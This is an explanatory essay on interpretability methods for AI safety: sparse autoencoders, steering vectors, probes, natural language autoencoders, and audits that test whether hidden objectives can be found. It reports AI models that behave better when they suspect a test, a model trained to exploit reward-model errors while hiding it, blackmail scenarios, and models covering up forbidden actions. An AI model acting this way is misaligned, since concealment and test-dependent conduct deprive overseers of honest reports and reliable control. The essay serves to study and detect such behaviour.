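By 2025 simple methods had beaten dictionaries in two large tests, and many researchers were losing interest in dictionaries. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think those tests covered only half of what dictionaries are for. In each test, researchers chose a concept in advance, then tried to detect it in a text or make a model write about it. Simply asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is hard to improve on. Dictionaries should be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

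One example is a study of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing the headlines and kept the dictionary entries whose activity predicted engagement. A language model then described what the headlines behind each entry had in common. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary, and human raters found them more helpful.

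A similar study is directly relevant to safety. Developers train chatbots on people's judgements about which answers are better, and researchers used a dictionary to see which properties of an answer predicted those judgements. People often preferred toxic answers, and they tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability, a property few people would have thought to test for.

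Most faults of dictionaries do little harm here, because once researchers have described a property in words, they can label all the answers from scratch without the dictionary. If an entry did not activate on some relevant answers because another entry had absorbed them, the new labels will include them. If three entries describe the same property, the researchers lose only a little time, since they don't need to know whether the property is one feature or several in the model.

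A missing entry still matters, because researchers never learn what they would have found with it. The method also needs an outcome for selecting entries, such as engagement or people's preferences. Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher has a question but can't say beforehand which concept answers it. Elhage and colleagues, however, hoped a complete list would reveal dangers nobody had thought to ask about. A dangerous ability that a model has never used doesn't help predict any outcome in the model's records, so selecting entries by outcome would miss it even if the dictionary had an entry for it.

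Researchers can also overlook an entry among all the others. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look at which entries were active. Even a short transcript can have thousands of activations to read, and many concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. The researchers therefore trained a dictionary on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. In one test, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active entry in the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged entries as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for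 the ordinary entries, because they leave out specific words and phrases.

### Testing an explanation by changing the model

An active entry often suggests a cause of the model's behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the activations and watching what the model does. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in the company's tests for misalignment but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the tests. When researchers weakened its internal representations of being tested and reran the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them.

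The basic method needs no dictionary. Researchers record the activations while the model reads a statement that it is undergoing a test, and again with a matched prompt that doesn't mention one. The difference gives a direction $v$, and they subtract some amount $\alpha$ of it while the model runs:

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{control}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v$$

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names the Sonnet work as one of the cases that influenced him, partly because simple steering did better than more complex methods.

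Anthropic later used such vectors on Claude Opus 4.6 in nine alignment tests, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In six tests, the model showed almost no sign of suspicion to begin with. In the other three, it voiced suspicion less and less as the researchers subtracted more of the vector, up to a tenth of the activations' typical length.

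In a small experiment, they also told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number in the user message. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers pushed the activations at a single token from "reward" towards "penalty", the model gave odd answers more often, and a random push had less effect. The result is fragile because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

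An intervention can support the claim that changing a direction changes a behaviour on the tested prompts, however many other features the researchers have missed. The direction doesn't have to be a single feature either, but if it isn't, the explanation may be wrong. For example, a vector for "this is a test" might also contain some general caution. Subtracting it could make the model misbehave by making it less careful, even if its representation of being tested had no effect on its behaviour. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, wouldn't reveal this.

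An intervention that changes nothing provides only weak evidence. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or made the intervention too weak, or the model may also represent the same thing in another way that the intervention missed. So an experiment like the one on Sonnet can show that a model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test, but finding no change doesn't show that the model would behave well in real use.

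### Watching for one known property

If researchers already know what they want to detect, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, and training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property is present.

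One of the two tests that discouraged people about dictionaries compared them with probes of this kind. It used 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each question, researchers trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token and another on the entries of a dictionary for the same model. The dictionary gave no advantage overall, and it didn't help when examples were scarce, badly labelled or mostly of one kind. In the other test, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods did better than a dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage.

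A probe doesn't use a list of features, so gaps in the list can't affect it. But someone has to name the property it should detect and collect reliable examples. Researchers can easily collect examples of happy tweets, but they can seldom tell which examples of strategic deception are genuine. A probe can also learn something that only accompanies the property in the examples, such as the style of the prompts that researchers wrote to provoke lies.

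Even a very good probe will raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare enough. Suppose that one session in 100,000 involves sabotage, and that a probe catches 99% of those sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million sessions, it would flag 99 of the 100 cases of sabotage along with about 100,000 harmless sessions, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The probe would still be useful, because people or other models could check 100,000 sessions far more easily than ten million. But the lack of a flag would give developers no information about any danger except the one they trained the probe to detect.

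Dictionary entries can also serve as probes. Anthropic's researchers look for entries that are active in worrying transcripts, then test for them in other transcripts. They can measure each entry's error rate without knowing whether the dictionary is complete.

### Turning activations into text

A dictionary can describe activations only in terms of its own entries, but some newer tools have a language model describe activations in ordinary English, without a fixed list.

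An activation oracle is a model trained to answer open questions about another model's activations. *LatentQA* presents an early version. Researchers train the oracle on activations from conversations where they already know the answers, for instance because an instruction specified the topic. They can then ask the oracle whether the other model is aware of being tested.

The question can mislead the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with data from earlier work, simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10%. They asked one oracle about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. Oracles also need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn.

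A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need questions. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A shortened second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two train together to make the expected error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\,\big], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

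Here $V$ is the verbaliser and $R$ the reconstructor. The formula doesn't reward text for being true or even readable, and in early attempts some pairs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and add a penalty that keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far. Reconstructions from their descriptions account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

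These descriptions have helped explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt plainly suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, and then found such examples. The descriptions could have been wrong in many details without affecting this result, because the training data provided independent evidence.

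Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The researchers pick 50 random tokens from a response, have the NLA describe the activations at each one, and flag the transcript if any description suggests such a suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. In one test of destructive coding, the NLA flagged 16% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, although the model never voiced a suspicion.

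Those percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentions a test, a harmless transcript has about a 5% chance of being flagged after 50 descriptions, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts. The measure can also be too low. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

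### Why a good description can still be false

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text a model has just read. One description of a passage about Korean history included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's aims this way.

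Good reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the system's decoder did. A description can identify an activation without giving useful information about it, a distinction that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

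The verbaliser and reconstructor might even develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting with known answers, and the pairs consistently came to rely on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of these changes damaged the reconstruction much, so they found little sign of a code based on exact wording. But translation can preserve a false statement, so these tests don't rule out a code made of false statements.

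More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on several auditing tasks. Every score rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that some scores fell, including the one for revealing how the model reached an answer in mathematics, even though reconstruction kept improving. Having a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds made the descriptions much more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

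Bazzani and Mossing had more success with knowledge that a model has but doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But none of their changes helped to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about this. The limitation would matter for a safety certificate, which would also have to cover what a model would do in other circumstances.

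NLAs are also too slow to use on every activation. At 500 tokens per description, describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several activations. This helped reveal invented facts, because the signs of invention were spread over a whole passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer.

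### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In an audit, people investigate a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers can test whether audits work by planting a fault and seeing who finds it.

Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025 with a version of Claude that they had trained to please reward models. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training, in place of a human judge. They first trained Claude on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 mistakes that all reward models make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they include chocolate. Further training taught Claude to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, and the fourth,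 which could only talk to the model, failed.

Since the successful teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show what the weights alone could have revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later experiments in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The dictionary may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data.

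Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a dictionary and an NLA on general text only, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original exercise. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Finding the odd habits was not enough. The dictionary had entries for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the bias of reward models, and it didn't reliably help. With the NLA, the agent typically provoked one of the habits and then found descriptions that connected it to known biases in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with no training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

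A successful audit supports an existence claim, in this case that the model has a certain hidden objective. Some descriptions can be false and some entries missing, as long as the auditors eventually find evidence they can confirm. But the audit fails if the list leaves out the objective itself, as the dictionary did. The result also depends on where the auditors look. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned the habits but never the bias of reward models. Agents did better when they could search only the first batch of training data, because with access to all of it they spent most of their time in the wrong part.

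### What a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or the auditors missed it. The planted objective gives a rough measure of how often they miss. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and $d$ the chance that the audit finds one if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

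$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

Suppose that $p$, the probability that a model has a hidden objective, is 10% before the audit. If $d$, the share of hidden objectives that an audit finds, is 15%, the best result for agents without training data, a clean audit lowers that probability only to 8.6%. With $d$ at 3%, it lowers it to 9.7%. An audit that found 90% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 1.1%.

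Repeating a weak audit would help if each attempt had a new, independent chance of success. If that chance were 15%, 15 clean audits would lower the probability that the model has the objective to just below 1%. But if the NLA reads a layer where the objective doesn't show, every attempt with it is likely to fail.

The 12 to 15% also comes from one objective planted in one model, and the rate at which agents find another could be much higher or lower. To estimate a general detection rate, researchers would have to plant many different faults and hide them from the auditors. If auditors found all of 20 varied faults, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss would still be about 14%, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To lower that bound to 1%, they would have to find about 300 in a row. Researchers would also have to run the same audit on models with no planted fault, because an auditor who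 always reports a hidden objective would find every planted one.

It is easier to train many models with planted secrets when the secrets are smaller. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret and had an NLA describe the difference. The description revealed the word for most of the models. This detection rate is encouraging, but a single word is much simpler than an objective, and an auditor may not have the original model to subtract.

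Researchers choose which faults to plant, so even a detection rate measured on many planted faults applies to a natural fault only if the natural fault resembles them. For example, a model trained on documents that spell out an objective may carry clearer traces of it than a model that develops an objective by accident. Planted faults can therefore show more convincingly that an audit is weak than that it is strong.

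### The laboratories change course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards uses like these. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they now try to solve problems that bear directly on safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and design something more complicated only when these fail. Nanda had been moving this way for some time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, described a more modest hope than full reverse-engineering, which was that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help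 people muddle through, provided that other techniques cover what is missed.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its output may miss more. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what happened inside them. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations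 into text looks more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that this approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Pragmatic researchers make the extra effort to work with a model's internals, yet compare their results with methods that avoid this effort. Over time, yogesh predicts, the research that survives will be whatever improves a score, whether or not it shows how the model works. The post's main example is the NLA. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, so the NLA doesn't explain the mechanism. Its verbaliser may also describe reasoning that never took place, so it may not be a dependable monitor either. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the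 machine or to improving the score.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains a partial answer. It allows curiosity-driven exploration, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check that the researchers learned something. This seems a fair reply to the complaint about NLAs, because an agent that finds a planted objective five times as often as before has gained something, even if nobody can explain how the verbaliser works. It is a weaker reply to the worry about which research survives, because work towards a full account of a network might produce nothing for years that a proxy task could measure. One commenter on the same post argued that people can hardly ever predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples.

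A proxy task normally tests whether a tool finds something that researchers already know is there. A tool could keep improving on such tasks without helping anyone justify the claim that nothing else is there, which enumerative safety requires. If the large laboratories fund only work that does well on these tasks, any progress towards a complete list will have to come from elsewhere.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took it to be an arbitrary mixture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. He also writes that, after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100% of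 the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If something similar is true of large language models, researchers might be able to use the list of neurons after all, since the only objection to it was that so many neurons seemed to have no short, true label.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others are doubtful. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, according to *Media Monitor*. OpenAI still took the hypothesis seriously, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if neurons were readable, features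 that are harmless alone could still be dangerous in combination.

### The uses compared

The table includes the safety certificate for comparison.

| Use | Claim it can support | Definition it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unexpected | This property exists and predicts this outcome | None beyond "dictionary entry", since researchers can check the description directly | A missing entry, or no outcome to select by |
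| Intervention | Changing this direction changes this behaviour on these prompts | A direction; it need not be a single feature | A direction that mixes in something else |
| Probe | This known property is probably present here | A definition of the property, with reliable examples | Bad examples, or a danger nobody named |
| Activations into text | This explanation is worth checking | None for finding leads; a way to tell true descriptions from false ones for anything more | False descriptions, or information the tool can't put into words |
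| Audit that finds a fault | This model has this fault | A definition of the fault | A gap that covers the fault itself |
| Audit that finds nothing | A fault like the planted ones is somewhat less likely | A definition of the kinds of fault, and a measured detection rate for them | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Safety certificate | No feature is dangerous or has a dangerous use | A definition of a feature that meets all four demands, with true labels | A single missed feature or dangerous combination |
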